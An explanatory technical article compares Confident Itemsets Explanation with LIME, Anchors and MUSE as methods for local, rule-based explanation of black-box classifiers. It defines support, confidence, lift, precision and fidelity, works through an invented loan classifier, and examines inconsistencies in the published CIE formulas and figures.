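# Rule-based local explanations of black-box classifiers, compared with LIME and Anchors

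## What a local explanation is and how rules are measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a loan application, an email or a patient's record, one label from a fixed list. A local explanation is an account of why a classifier gave one input its label. Rule-based local explanations use combinations of feature values that tend to occur with the label, such as "under 25 and without a job" for a refused loan. Confident Itemsets Explanation (CIE) finds these combinations by counting them in records the classifier has labelled. Its best-known alternatives are LIME, which fits a small weighted sum around the input, and Anchors, which looks for a single if-then rule by altering the input and checking whether the label changes.

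Local explanations are of interest mainly for black boxes. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) use this term for any predictor whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for a person to interpret. Their examples range from neural networks to hard-coded expert systems. They assume only that a user can query the system as often as necessary, so an explanation of a black-box classifier relies on the labels it returns for inputs and not on its inner workings.

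*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls methods that respect this limit model-agnostic. They work on any classifier, whereas a model-specific method works on only one type. A model-agnostic method's only evidence is a set of inputs and the labels the classifier returned for them, so the choice of inputs shapes the explanation. Much of the disagreement between CIE and its alternatives is about which inputs to use.

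### Reasons for a single label

Some people have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling that followed. Under EU data protection law, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may well satisfy this duty, but handing over the algorithm does not.

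American lenders have a comparable duty under Regulation B of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quotes the relevant text, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, indicate the principal ones, and do more than say that the applicant's score was too low. The CFPB's official interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons. The circular applies the duty to black-box models as well. A footnote adds that explanations computed after the fact, like those compared here, only approximate the model, and that the lender must still be able to validate the approximation.

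Explanations also have more practical uses, such as helping someone decide whether to accept a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. If the doctor sees that the prediction rests on sneezing and headache, and that the absence of fatigue counted against it, the doctor can use medical knowledge to decide whether to accept it. An explanation can also expose a model that works for bad reasons, which can't be detected from its accuracy alone. The same paper examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one of its predictions gave prominence to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion.

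### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation gives the reasons for the label of one record and leaves most of the model undescribed. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls this outcome explanation and distinguishes it from model explanation, where the aim is a comprehensible predictor that imitates the black box everywhere. The argument for explaining only one outcome is that the boundary between labels may be arbitrarily complicated over the whole range of inputs but still simple in the neighbourhood of any one input, meaning among the real or artificial inputs that resemble it. This is an assumption about typical classifiers, and no theorem guarantees it for a given input.

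Two explanations of the same model can therefore differ without either being wrong. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a model that predicts whether a Lending Club loan will turn out bad. For one applicant, the explanation was a single condition, a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For another, whose loan was predicted to be good, the explanation combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan size between $5,400 and $10,000. A reader who saw only the first explanation might conclude that the model ignores loan size.

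Many methods, local or global, work through a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the black box. In local explanation the surrogate usually has to imitate it only near one input. The standard test of a surrogate is fidelity: how often the explanation method gives the same label as the black box. If the black box is *b* and the surrogate is *c*, then over *N* inputs

fidelity = (number of inputs *x* with *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)) / *N*.

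Accuracy is defined in the same way as fidelity, but with the true label in place of *b*(*x*), so the two can differ. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020), which introduced CIE, gives the example of a person in a census dataset who earned more than $50,000 a year. A neural network predicted $50,000 or less, and CIE gave the same wrong label. This counts as an error in accuracy but a success in fidelity, because the task was to imitate the network.

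Fidelity measures only whether the surrogate and the black box assign the same labels, so a high score does not show that they use the same features. A surrogate can give the same label as the black box on every record while relying on a feature the black box never uses, if that feature always accompanies one the black box does use.

### Weights and rules

Local explanations come in two main forms. The first, which LIME produces, is a list of weights, one for each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. In the flu example, sneezing and headache would have positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative one.

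The second form is an if-then rule. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old without a job or a car who asks to borrow 10,000 and is refused. They explain the refusal with this rule: if age is at most 25, job is "none" and the amount is above 5,000, then deny. The rule applies only to applicants who meet all three conditions.

Weights show at a glance which features mattered most, but not which inputs they apply to, so a reader may apply them to an input for which they are wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues made this their main argument for rules. A rule states which inputs it covers but, as Guidotti and colleagues point out in their survey, does not show which of its conditions is the most important. Rules can also conflict when one record satisfies both a rule that ends in "approve" and another that ends in "deny", so a method that uses several rules needs a way to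 resolve such conflicts. CIE is a rule-based method, but it resembles weight-based methods in that it assigns a number to each combination of feature values and adds the numbers up.

Even methods that produce the same form of explanation often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six weight-based methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings. An explanation therefore depends partly on the method, and readers need to know what its numbers measure.

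### Items, itemsets and the numbers attached to them

An item is one feature with one value or range, or one word in a text. Moradi and Samwald write an item from tabular data as a feature, an operator and a value, so a working week of 60 hours becomes "hours-per-week, in, [46, 60]". In CIE, the user chooses the ranges. An itemset is a set of items that can occur together in an input, and it matches any input that contains all of them. A rule is an itemset together with the label it indicates.

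The basic measures all come from counting. Suppose a classifier has labelled 760 of 1,000 records "low" and the other 240 "high". One item occurs in 100 of the records, 96 of which are labelled "low".

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Support | records with the item ÷ all records | 100/1,000 = 0.10 |
| Class support for "low" | "low" records with the item ÷ all "low" records | 96/760 ≈ 0.13 |
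| Confidence for "low" | "low" records with the item ÷ records with the item | 96/100 = 0.96 |
| Base rate of "low" | "low" records ÷ all records | 760/1,000 = 0.76 |
| Lift for "low" | confidence ÷ base rate | 0.96/0.76 ≈ 1.26 |

Class support and confidence have the same numerator and are easy to mix up. Confidence estimates the probability of the label given the item, while class support estimates the probability of the item given the label. In this example, the item is a strong sign of "low", but only about one in eight "low" records contains it.

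Lift adjusts for how common a label is by dividing the rule's confidence by the label's base rate. An item present in all 1,000 records would have a confidence of 0.76 for "low" but a lift of exactly 1, because its presence gives no information about the label. A lift below 1 means that the label is less likely when the item is present. The item in the table has a confidence of 0.04 for "high", against a base rate of 0.24, so its lift is about 0.17.

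The word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier's training data is a real example. Ribeiro and colleagues found it in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of the texts that contained it were in the class "Atheism". Its support is therefore 0.22 and its confidence is 0.99. Its lift depends on how common the class was. If half the texts were in "Atheism", the lift would be 1.98. These figures use the labels that came with the texts, but explaining a black box requires counting the labels that the black box assigned, whether or not they were correct.

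Papers define the support of a rule differently. *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Hsu and Ma, 1998) gives an example with ten records, three of which contain a certain itemset. Two of those three belong to class 1. Liu, Hsu and Ma count only the records that have both the itemset and the class, so the rule's support is 20%. Counting every record that contains the itemset would give 30%. The confidence is two thirds under either definition.

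Two further measures belong to methods that make up their own data. Perturbation means changing parts of an input and asking the black box again. The precision of a rule is the share, among perturbed inputs that satisfy the rule, that keep the original label. Ribeiro and colleagues write it as

prec(*A*) = E<sub>D(*z*|*A*)</sub>[1<sub>*f*(*x*) = *f*(*z*)</sub>],

where *x* is the original input, *f* is the black box, *A* is the rule, and *z* is a perturbed input drawn from those that satisfy *A*. The indicator 1 takes the value one when the two labels agree and zero when they differ, so its average is a proportion. Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule applies, and in Anchors those inputs are again perturbed ones.

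Precision resembles confidence, and coverage resembles support. However, confidence is measured on existing records, with whatever correlations they contain, while precision is measured on inputs the method generates, some of which may not correspond to any possible person or text. The same rule can therefore have high confidence and low precision, or the reverse.

### From shopping baskets to explanations

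*Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) introduced association rules, which are found by counting how often items occur together. In supermarket sales, for instance, a rule might state that customers who buy certain products together tend to buy a third. Any product could stand on the right-hand side of such a rule. In 1998 Liu and colleagues kept only the rules whose right-hand side is a class label and built a classifier from them, called CBA. It ranks its rules by confidence and labels a new record with the first rule that matches. Such a model, known as an associative classifier, learns from the true labels and makes the predictions itself, so it needs no separate explanation method. LIME, introduced in 2016, instead explains an existing black box by fitting a weighted sum to its predictions. Two years later, its three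 inventors proposed Anchors, which replaced the weights with a rule. In 2020 Moradi and Samwald returned to itemset counting with CIE, applying it to the labels a black box had assigned to real records. They avoided randomly perturbed records because these may contain combinations of values that never occur.

### A loan classifier to work through by hand

An invented lender makes it possible to try each method on the same case and to check the result against a known truth. The lender records four yes-or-no features of every applicant:

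- INCOME: the applicant has a sufficient income.
- LOWDEBT: the applicant has little debt.
- PAYSLIP: the applicant has supplied a payslip.
- PHONE: the applicant has given a phone number.

The classifier approves an application only if INCOME and LOWDEBT are both "yes", and refuses it otherwise. PAYSLIP always equals INCOME in the lender's data, but the classifier never reads it. PHONE has no bearing on the label or on the other features. INCOME, LOWDEBT and PHONE are independent of one another, and each is "yes" for half the applicants. In a typical batch of 1,000 the counts are:

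| INCOME | PAYSLIP | LOWDEBT | PHONE yes | PHONE no | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 125 | 125 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 125 | 125 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 125 | 125 | refuse |
| no | no | no | 125 | 125 | refuse |

One applicant in four is approved, so the base rate is 0.25 for "approve" and 0.75 for "refuse". Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen combinations, but only eight occur in the data. The classifier can still be queried on the other eight, in which PAYSLIP and INCOME differ. It would apply the same rule to them, so it would approve an applicant with income and low debt but no payslip.

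The applicant whose label needs explaining has "yes" on all four features, and the classifier approves the loan.

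## How itemsets are mined from a classifier's predictions

Before explaining any input, CIE collects the black box's label for every record in a dataset and searches the labelled records for itemsets associated with each label. To explain an input, it then only looks up which of the stored itemsets the input contains. The explanation is local in that this lookup depends on the input, but the confidences come from the whole dataset, including records that do not resemble the input.

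Moradi and Samwald describe the first step as dividing the feature space into subspaces, one for each class. Each subspace is a group of records that received the same label, so two applicants whom a lender refused for unrelated reasons belong to the same subspace.

### Turning records into items

Each record must become a set of items before the search can start. A category, such as "Private" for type of employer, becomes an item unchanged. A number becomes the user-defined range that contains it. Moradi and Samwald give an example of six ranges for weekly working hours in Adult, a census dataset: up to 15, 16–30, 31–45, 46–60, 61–75, and 76 or more. With these ranges, CIE can't distinguish a person who works 46 hours from one who works 60. An Adult record has 14 features, so it becomes a set of 14 items.

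A text becomes the set of its words. For example, TREC, a collection of questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, includes a question about the fastest commercial automobile on sale in the US. It becomes "what", "is", "the", "fastest" and so on. Word order is lost, and a repeated word counts once. Only words that are present become items, so CIE can't use a word's absence as a reason, whereas LIME's flu explanation used the absence of fatigue. Tables don't have this problem if they record "no" as a value. In the loan data, INCOME = no is an item just like INCOME = yes.

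### The search

For each label, CIE computes the confidence of each individual item that occurs in records with that label, and keeps the items that reach a user-chosen minimum. It joins these items into pairs, keeps the pairs that reach the same minimum, joins pairs that share an item into triples, and so on. Larger sets must also meet the subset condition, which requires every smaller set inside them to have passed. The search ends at a maximum size, or earlier if no sets pass in a round.

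```
Input: dataset D, black box f, minimum confidence min_conf,
       maximum number of items max_K

turn every record in D into a set of items
ask f for the label of every record

for each label c:
    L[1] = all items that occur in records labelled c
           and have confidence(item, c) >= min_conf
    K = 2
    while K <= max_K and L[K-1] is not empty:
        L[K] = empty set
        for each two itemsets A and B in L[K-1] that share K-2 items:
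            S = A ∪ B
            if S occurs in at least one record
               and every subset of S with K-1 items is in L[K-1]
               and confidence(S, c) >= min_conf:
                add S to L[K]
        K = K + 1
    store L[1], L[2], ... as the confident itemsets for c
```

Confidence has its standard meaning here, although the formula printed in the paper gives a different ratio. The loop also differs from the published pseudocode, which reverses the condition and continues while no itemset has been added or when K equals the maximum. Under that condition, a search that had found some single items would usually stop before forming any pairs. The paper's prose describes the loop correctly, and its examples contain pairs and triples. The check that *S* occurs in at least one record is also not in the paper. Without it, the search could join two ranges of the same feature,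 which no record can contain together, and then divide by zero.

One of the paper's examples uses a neural network's predictions on the Adult dataset, with a minimum confidence of 0.7. For the label "$50,000 or less", working for a private employer has a confidence of 0.783 and being female has 0.891. Together they have a confidence of 0.907, and adding "no capital loss" raises it to 0.913.

### Frequent itemsets and MUSE

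CIE takes its round-by-round search from Apriori, the classic algorithm for finding frequent itemsets, meaning itemsets whose support reaches a minimum. With *d* items there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> possible itemsets, so counting them all soon becomes impossible as *d* grows. Apriori therefore counts an itemset only if all its smaller subsets are frequent. *Association Analysis* (Tan, Steinbach and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five shopping baskets, six products and a minimum count of three. Cola and eggs occur too rarely, so the algorithm forms no pairs that contain them. The other four products make six pairs, of which four are frequent, and only one triple (bread, milk and diapers) consists entirely of frequent pairs. Apriori counts 13 itemsets in total, instead of all 41 that have up to three products. It still finds every frequent itemset, because adding a product to a set can't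 increase the number of baskets that contain the whole set.

MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), the main rule-based method that Moradi and Samwald compare with CIE, also builds its rules from frequent itemsets. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, designed it to describe a whole model with two-level rules. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise, and inner rules give the black box's label for different members of that group. Apriori finds the candidate conditions, which in their experiments had to hold for at least 1% of the records. An optimiser then selects a small set of rules, at most 20 in those experiments, that agree with the black box, rarely overlap and contain few conditions.

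If no rule applies to a record, MUSE assigns the most common label among the training records that no rule covers. If several rules apply, it follows the one that agrees most often with the black box. Users can choose the features that appear in the outer conditions, so a doctor interested in exercise and smoking can organise the explanation around those features.

MUSE therefore discards rare conditions before considering how they relate to any label. Moradi and Samwald object that a feature value can be rare in the whole dataset and still be an almost certain sign of one label. They consider this problem worst in text, where the most frequent words occur in documents of every class. In their TREC example, the words "saliva", "ribavirin" and "charcoal" each have a confidence of 1.0 for questions about substances, but each occurs in only about 3% of the questions with that label. TREC has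 50 classes, so if this one contained an equal share of the questions, each word would appear in about 0.06% of the whole dataset, far below MUSE's 1% threshold.

They also object that rule sets of this kind do not show how strongly a condition is associated with a label. They add that the optimisers remove overlapping rules, even though overlaps can show where a model's decisions are uncertain.

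Arguments for mining rare rules predate CIE. *Efficient Mining of High Confidence Association Rules without Support Thresholds* (1999) gives the example of an unusual combination of factors that has always caused some disease, which a support threshold would exclude. Wang, He and colleagues, in *Mining Confident Rules Without Support Requirement*, add that most topics in a document collection have several alternative characteristics, each found in only a few documents.

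However, a support threshold also filters out coincidental associations, and CIE's search has no such threshold. A word that occurs once in the dataset has a confidence of 1 for whatever label its text received. A text with ten such words would produce ten single items, 45 pairs and 120 triples, all with a confidence of 1. The subset condition removes none of them, because all their subsets also have a confidence of 1. Moradi and Samwald use support only later, to rank itemsets in descriptions of whole classes.

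Moradi and Samwald's argument about text is more convincing as a criticism of frequent words than of MUSE. Lakkaraju and colleagues built MUSE for features that people can interpret, such as age and gender, and tested it on court, school and health records. Moradi and Samwald wrote the version that uses words.

To summarise a whole class, CIE selects a subset of its itemsets to maximise a weighted sum of six measures: fidelity, coverage, and four that reward having few itemsets, few items, short itemsets and little overlap. It searches for this subset with an approximate local search, which starts from the best single itemset and keeps deleting or exchanging itemsets as long as the sum improves enough.

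### Medical concepts in place of words

Single words make poor items when one thing has several names. BioCIE, a version of CIE for medical text, first replaces the words with concepts. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification*, take the concepts from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 100 medical vocabularies, classifications and ontologies. A program called MetaMap matches phrases in each text to UMLS concepts. One of their sample sentences, about chemotherapy for patients with "brain metastases from nsclc", has 13 words and becomes six items:

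- Evaluation
- Role
- Chemotherapy
- Patients
- Metastatic malignant neoplasm to brain
- Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma

The search then proceeds exactly as in CIE, with the same subset condition. Texts with "nsclc" and texts with the full name of the disease now count towards the same item, and a phrase such as "combination chemotherapy" stays whole. In one explanation, the concept "combination chemotherapy" has a confidence of 1.0 for the label "treatment for disease", small cell carcinoma of the lung has 0.96, and the two together have 1.0.

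The drawback is that the classifier still takes words as input. If it reacted to the abbreviation "nsclc" but not to the full name, BioCIE would count both kinds of text together and hide the difference. It could also hide reliance on an accidental feature of the wording, like the header words in the newsgroup classifier. BioCIE is therefore better suited to checking whether a model has learned sensible medical associations than to finding which words trigger its predictions.

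Concepts do not remove the problem of rare items either. *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020) uses the same procedure with a minimum confidence of 0.7, which gave the best balance between fidelity and explanation size. In one example, the classifier gave the label "treatment only" to a sentence about patients who had several tests before methylphenidate therapy. The explanation lists a brain scan and intelligence tests, both with a confidence of 1.0, as well as a behaviour checklist and a neurological examination, but not methylphenidate, the only treatment in the sentence. The confidences alone can't establish whether the classifier relied on the tests or the tests just happen to occur in texts with this label.

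### What the subset condition discards

Apriori can safely reject a set if one of its subsets has too little support, because support never rises when a set grows. But adding an item to the left-hand side of a rule can raise or lower its confidence, as Tan and colleagues note. In CIE's examples from the TREC data, "solid" has a confidence of 0.78 for the substance label and "liquid" has 0.8, but the two together have 1.0. CIE finds the pair when the minimum confidence is 0.7, but at 0.85 it would reject both words and never test the pair, even though the pair meets that minimum.

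On the loan classifier, this failure changes the label. The table shows the items of the applicant with "yes" on all four features, along with the pair that the classifier uses.

| Itemset | Records | Confidence for "approve" | Confidence for "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCOME | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LOWDEBT | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PAYSLIP | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PHONE | 500 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| INCOME and LOWDEBT | 250 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

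Suppose the minimum confidence is 0.6. No single item reaches it for "approve", so the search for that label ends after the first round. The pair INCOME and LOWDEBT has a confidence of 1 and would have passed, but CIE never forms it. For "refuse", PHONE passes with 0.75, which is the base rate. The other items that pass for "refuse" are PHONE = no and the "no" values of INCOME, LOWDEBT and PAYSLIP, none of which this applicant has. PHONE is therefore the only itemset that matches the applicant, and CIE labels an approved applicant "refuse" because of a feature the classifier ignores.

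The same happens to every approved applicant, because PHONE = no also has a confidence of 0.75 for "refuse". CIE would label all 1,000 applicants "refuse" and still reach a fidelity of 75%.

If the minimum confidence is lowered to 0.5, INCOME, LOWDEBT and PAYSLIP all pass for "approve", and the search finds the right pair. They also pass for "refuse", since their confidence is 0.5 for both labels. The drawback is that the number of itemsets that match the applicant grows from one to sixteen, seven for "approve" and nine for "refuse", which is a lot for a rule with two conditions.

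The problem also gets worse as the black box's rule gets longer. Suppose a classifier approves only applicants who meet *k* independent conditions, each of which holds for half of them. One condition alone then has a confidence for "approve" of

(1/2)<sup>*k*−1</sup>,

which is 0.5 for two conditions, 0.25 for three and about 0.06 for five. The minimum would have to fall to that level before the search could begin to assemble the rule, and at 0.06 it would exclude very little. The examples that Moradi and Samwald publish use minimums between 0.5 and 0.8.

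Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) point out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that a variable that is useless alone can be useful in combination with others. The extreme case is an exclusive-or classifier, which approves an applicant if exactly one of two conditions holds. If the conditions are independent and each holds for half the applicants, either condition alone has a confidence of 0.5 for both labels, while the two together determine the outcome.

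Wang and colleagues describe a shortcut that does work for confidence. If a rule reaches the minimum confidence, then for any feature it leaves out, at least one value of that feature can be added without lowering the confidence. This is because the shorter rule's confidence is a weighted average of the confidences of the longer rules made by adding each value. For example, half of the applicants with sufficient income have little debt, and the confidence for "approve" is 1 for that half and 0 for the other, so INCOME has a confidence of 0.5.

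A search based on this property has to run in the opposite direction, from complete records down to single items. It finds every confident rule, but Wang and colleagues had to consider millions of candidates for an artificial table with nine features, and store them on disk. There were so many candidates mostly because there were so many confident rules to find, since about two in three candidates were confident rules. Starting from complete records is infeasible for text, where each word in the vocabulary would be a feature.

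Explaining a single input is a much smaller task, because only itemsets contained in that input matter. An Adult record with 14 items contains 14 single items, 91 pairs and 364 triples. A computer can easily count how often each of these 469 itemsets occurs in a dataset of about 48,000 records, so CIE could drop the subset condition for tables like this one. A medical abstract with 120 different words is harder because it contains about 288,000 itemsets of up to three words.

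Dropping the condition would also make explanations longer. On the loan classifier, with the minimum at 0.6 and no limit on size, the approved applicant would match six itemsets for "approve", all with a confidence of 1. One is the true pair, INCOME with LOWDEBT. Another has PAYSLIP in place of INCOME, and the other four add PAYSLIP, PHONE or both to one of these pairs. The search would find the real reason but not show which of the six it is. A limit of two items would leave only the two pairs, which are indistinguishable in the lender's data anyway.

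### How ranges can hide a cut-off

The choice of ranges can remove a pattern before the search starts. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2010) contain a small table of people who do or do not chat online, in four-year age groups. Chatting is common from 16 to 23, where 22 of 27 people do it, and much less common just below and above those ages. With 16–23 as one range, the confidence is 0.81, well above the slides' 65% minimum. If the ranges are 12–19 and 20–27 instead, the confidences are 0.61 and 0.59, so both fall below the minimum and the pattern is lost.

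The same can happen to a cut-off inside a black box. Suppose a simpler lender's classifier approves everyone with a monthly income of at least €2,500, and a user chooses the ranges €1,000–1,999, €2,000–2,999 and €3,000–3,999. With 300 applicants in each range and incomes spread evenly, the confidences for "approve" are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the minimum confidence is 0.6, the middle range falls below it for both labels. CIE then can't use income to explain the predictions for the applicants closest to the cut-off.

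An uneven spread can be more misleading. If 200 of the 300 applicants in the middle range earn €2,500 or more, the range has a confidence of 0.67 for "approve" and passes. An income of €2,100 then counts in favour of approval, even though the classifier refuses an applicant who earns that amount. Using income alone, CIE would mislabel 100 of the 900 applicants. Its fidelity would still be 89%, and the explanation would not show the boundary at €2,500.

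Narrower ranges reduce the error. Because CIE has no minimum support, they do not cause it to lose patterns, as they would in a search for frequent itemsets. However, each range then covers few people, so its confidence is less reliable, and an applicant cannot tell from an item such as "€2,500–2,599" that any higher income would also do. In *Mining Quantitative Association Rules in Large Relational Tables*, Srikant and Agrawal propose starting with narrow ranges and merging neighbours where necessary. They also introduce measures of how much information is lost by using ranges, and warn that the method can produce too many similar rules. CIE has no comparable step. It also does not query the black box at different incomes to see where its label changes, which would be the simplest remedy.

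## What the confidence of one itemset means

The CIE papers by Moradi and Samwald all print the same formula for the confidence of an itemset *ci* for a class *C*:

Confidence(*ci*, *C*) = P(*ci* | *C*) / P(*ci*).

The numerator is the class support and the denominator is the share of all records that contain the itemset. Since P(*ci* | *C*) equals P(*ci* and *C*) / P(*C*), the formula can be rearranged:

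P(*ci* | *C*) / P(*ci*) = P(*ci* and *C*) / (P(*C*) × P(*ci*)) = P(*C* | *ci*) / P(*C*).

The last expression is ordinary confidence divided by the base rate. The printed formula therefore defines lift, not confidence.

But the values in the papers can't be lifts. Lift is above 1 whenever an itemset makes a label more likely, and no itemset in the papers' examples scores above 1. The word "saliva" scores 1.0 for TREC questions about substances. If one question in fifty had that label and the word occurred only in those questions, its lift would be 50. A minimum of 0.7 would also make little sense for lift, because it would admit itemsets that make the label less likely.

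The Adult census data allow a direct check. *PLUTO* (2014), a paper on logistic regression trees, uses 30,162 of the records as an example. Women make up 9,782 of them, or 32.4%, and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, so the ordinary confidence of "female" for the lower-income label is about 0.89. CIE's figures give "female" a class support of 0.386, so the printed formula would yield 0.386/0.324, or about 1.19. Moradi and Samwald report a confidence of 0.891. They counted a neural network's predictions, while *PLUTO* counts recorded incomes, but this difference is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.89 and 1.19.

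In the Adult list of itemsets for the lower-income label, two rows appear to have confidence and class support swapped. The list gives "no capital gain" a confidence of 0.958 and a class support of 0.794, and "no capital loss" 0.970 and 0.774. In the explanations of individual people, the same two items have confidences of 0.794 and 0.774. The list also contains four larger itemsets that add one of these items to a group already listed, such as people aged 21 to 30. In each case, about 97% of the group's lower-income members remain, which fits class supports of 0.958 and 0.970 much better than 0.794 and 0.774.

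The mistake makes "no capital loss" look like the strongest single sign of a low income. With the columns corrected, "no capital loss" is true of about 95% of people in the data and has one of the lowest confidences in the list. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) discusses twenty biases that could distort how people read rules. One is "confusion of the inverse", which here would mean reading class support as confidence.

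### High scores for common labels

An item can have a high confidence just because its label is common. The Adult dataset has 48,842 records, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996). According to a copy of its documentation titled *uci census codebook*, 76.07% of the records have an income of $50,000 or less, or 75.22% if records with unknown values are left out. An item unrelated to income would have a confidence of about 0.76 for the lower-income label.

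The table shows how this changes the explanation for the person who earned more than $50,000 but whom both the network and CIE put in the lower group. It approximates the base rates with the recorded shares, 0.761 and 0.239. The exact base rates would be the shares among the network's own labels.

| Item | Label it supports | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education level 9–12 | $50,000 or less | 0.818 | 1.08 |
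| No capital loss | $50,000 or less | 0.774 | 1.02 |
| Native country is the United States | $50,000 or less | 0.755 | 0.99 |
| Associate degree (academic) | $50,000 or less | 0.752 | 0.99 |
| Capital gain of at least $1,001 | more than $50,000 | 0.625 | 2.61 |
| Self-employed, incorporated | more than $50,000 | 0.536 | 2.24 |

CIE lists being from the United States as evidence for a low income, but it makes a low income very slightly less likely. Excluding the records with unknown values would raise its lift to just above 1, which is no more informative. Only the two items with the lowest confidences change the odds much, and they make the higher income more likely, which this person actually had.

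By contrast, working in the "other service" occupations has a confidence of 0.958 for the lower-income label and a lift of 1.26. Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the label's base rate, so the maximum is 1.31 for the lower-income label and 4.18 for the higher-income label. Lifts for different labels are therefore not fully comparable either, but a lift of 1 has the same meaning for both.

Dividing by the base rate changes how itemsets for different labels compare and which ones belong in the explanation. The order of itemsets for the same label stays the same because they share a divisor. With the minimum confidence of 0.5 used in this example, an item can cut the probability of the lower-income label from 0.76 to 0.5 and still count as evidence for it, while an item for the higher-income label must more than double that label's probability to qualify. The problem is smaller for TREC, where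 a confidence of 0.7 is far above the base rate of any rare label.

Researchers on association rules knew about this weakness long before CIE. *Rare Association Rule Mining for Network Intrusion Detection* (2016) gives the example of a supermarket where 95% of all customers buy salt, but only 80% of those who buy soy do. The rule that soy buyers also buy salt looks strong at 80% confidence, even though they are less likely to buy salt than customers overall. In *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules* (2008), Hahsler and Hornik simulated a month of grocery sales in which every product sold independently of the others. Confidence still rose with the popularity of the product on the rule's right-hand side, and in real sales data this effect dominated the measure.

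A search can return millions of misleading rules. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, cite a search of Covtype, a standard benchmark dataset, that used minimum support and confidence thresholds. In each of the top 197,183,686 rules, the condition made the outcome less likely.

### Scores based on one or two records

The TREC example shows that a perfect confidence score may rest on very little evidence. The class supports listed for the substance label are 0.029, 0.058 and 0.117, which match 1/34, 2/34 and 4/34 cut off after three decimals. The class therefore probably had 34 questions, with "ribavirin" in one of them. Its confidence of 1.0 means that the classifier gave the substance label to that one question.

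In Moradi and Samwald's definitions, the dataset on which CIE computes confidence includes the record being explained. If a word occurs only in that record, its perfect confidence reflects only the classifier's prediction for that record. Excluding the record would remove this circularity, but the word's confidence would then be undefined.

Some of the TREC values do not fit this reading. A word found in two substance questions can have a confidence of 1, 0.67, 0.5 or less, depending on how many other questions contain it. "Hardest" occurs in two, but its confidence is given as 0.93. "Solid", "liquid" and "organic" each occur in one, so their confidence should be either 1 or no more than 0.5, but the paper gives 0.78, 0.8 and 0.87. The printed formula does not produce these numbers either. The confidences and class supports may come from different sets of questions, although the definitions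 mention only one set.

Similar scores can also come from very different amounts of evidence. In CIE's explanations of two TREC questions, "stadium", "mile" and "mountain" each have a confidence of 0.666 for some label, and "when" has 0.661 for questions about dates. If these are ordinary confidences, a word could score 0.666 by occurring in just three questions, two of which have the label. But "when" must occur in at least 56 questions, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 0.661.

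A simple remedy is the Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary record for each label before computing the share. If *n* records contain the itemset, *k* of them have the label and there are *Q* labels, the corrected confidence is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + *Q*).

With two labels, a single record then gives 2/3 instead of 1. With TREC's 50 labels, the correction is too strong, because it adds 50 imaginary questions to every count. A word would have to occur in 114 questions, all with the same label, to reach 0.7, which is impossible for a label that has only 34 questions. A weaker version adds a small number *m* of imaginary records and divides them among the labels in proportion to their base rates. If the label's base rate is *p*, the result is (*k* + *mp*) / (*n* + *m*). The table uses *m* = 2 and *p* = 0.02.

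| Records with the label ÷ records with the itemset | Confidence | Laplace, 2 labels | Laplace, 50 labels | Base-rate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 4/5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 34/34 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 900/1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Under the base-rate version, a word must appear in at least five questions, all with the same label, to reach a confidence of 0.7. For words with large counts, every correction except the one for 50 labels barely changes the confidence.

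Lift is also unreliable when counts are small. Hahsler and Hornik consider two unrelated itemsets that each occur in 1% of 10,000 transactions. The itemsets should occur together once on average, but there is a 26% chance that they do so at least twice, which would give a lift of 2 or more. Hahsler and Hornik also simulated sales, and 50 rules had a lift above 2 even after they removed the rarest pairs.

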